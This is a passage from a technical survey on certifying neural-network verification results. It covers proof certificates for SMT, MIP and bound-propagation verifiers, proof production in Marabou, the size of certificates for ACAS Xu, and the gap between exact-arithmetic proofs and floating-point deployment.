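| SMT search | The phase choices and learned clauses, with multipliers for each contradiction | Add up the constraints, and confirm that the clauses rule out every case |
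| MIP | The branching tree, multipliers for each final LP, and a derivation of every cutting plane | Check each cut and each LP, and confirm that the branches cover every case |
| Branch-and-bound with bound propagation | The splits, with the slopes α and multipliers β for each closed subproblem | Repeat the backward pass once per subproblem, rounding the bound down |

Bound propagation is well suited to independent checking, because its bounds are valid for any permitted α and β. Results from a commercial MIP solver such as Gurobi are harder to certify, because an outside program can't check cuts that the solver does not export.

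Isac and colleagues added proof certificates to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), using Farkas' lemma and extra rules for ReLUs. They report that the method produced proofs in almost all cases on ACAS Xu, with minimal overhead. This result is for small networks and a simplex-based verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that such proof production is tied to one verifier and can't be used to test others.

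Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer address that limitation in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. Their format records a tree of ReLU phases, which many verifiers can produce whatever bounds they use. A separate checker then independently establishes that each leaf contains no counterexample. This keeps the certificate short but leaves more work for the checker.

Storing the multipliers instead can make the certificate large. Reluplex needed 548,496 splits to prove property 6 of ACAS Xu. If each split created two branches and each closed branch needed one 8-byte number for each of the network's 305 weighted sums, the certificate would take up about 1.3 GB. Better bounds would make it smaller by reducing the number of branches. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs of "holds" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

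Even a perfect certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its calculations. Jia and Rinard discuss ways to close this gap. A verifier can round every bound in the safe direction and allow for the deployed software's rounding errors, but the proof then applies only to that way of computing the network. PyRAT's developers say that its analysis is sound for floating-point numbers on a CPU. They don't say the same of its GPU mode, and the 2026 entry ran on a GPU machine.

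The other way is to change the network so that rounding errors can't affect its output. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of some number s. Suppose s is 0.01 and the software's error is always below 0.001. If the software computes 0.0304, the exact value must be 0.03, so rounding to the nearest multiple of s removes the error. The verifier and the deployed network would then compute the same function, but Jia and Rinard note that there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones.
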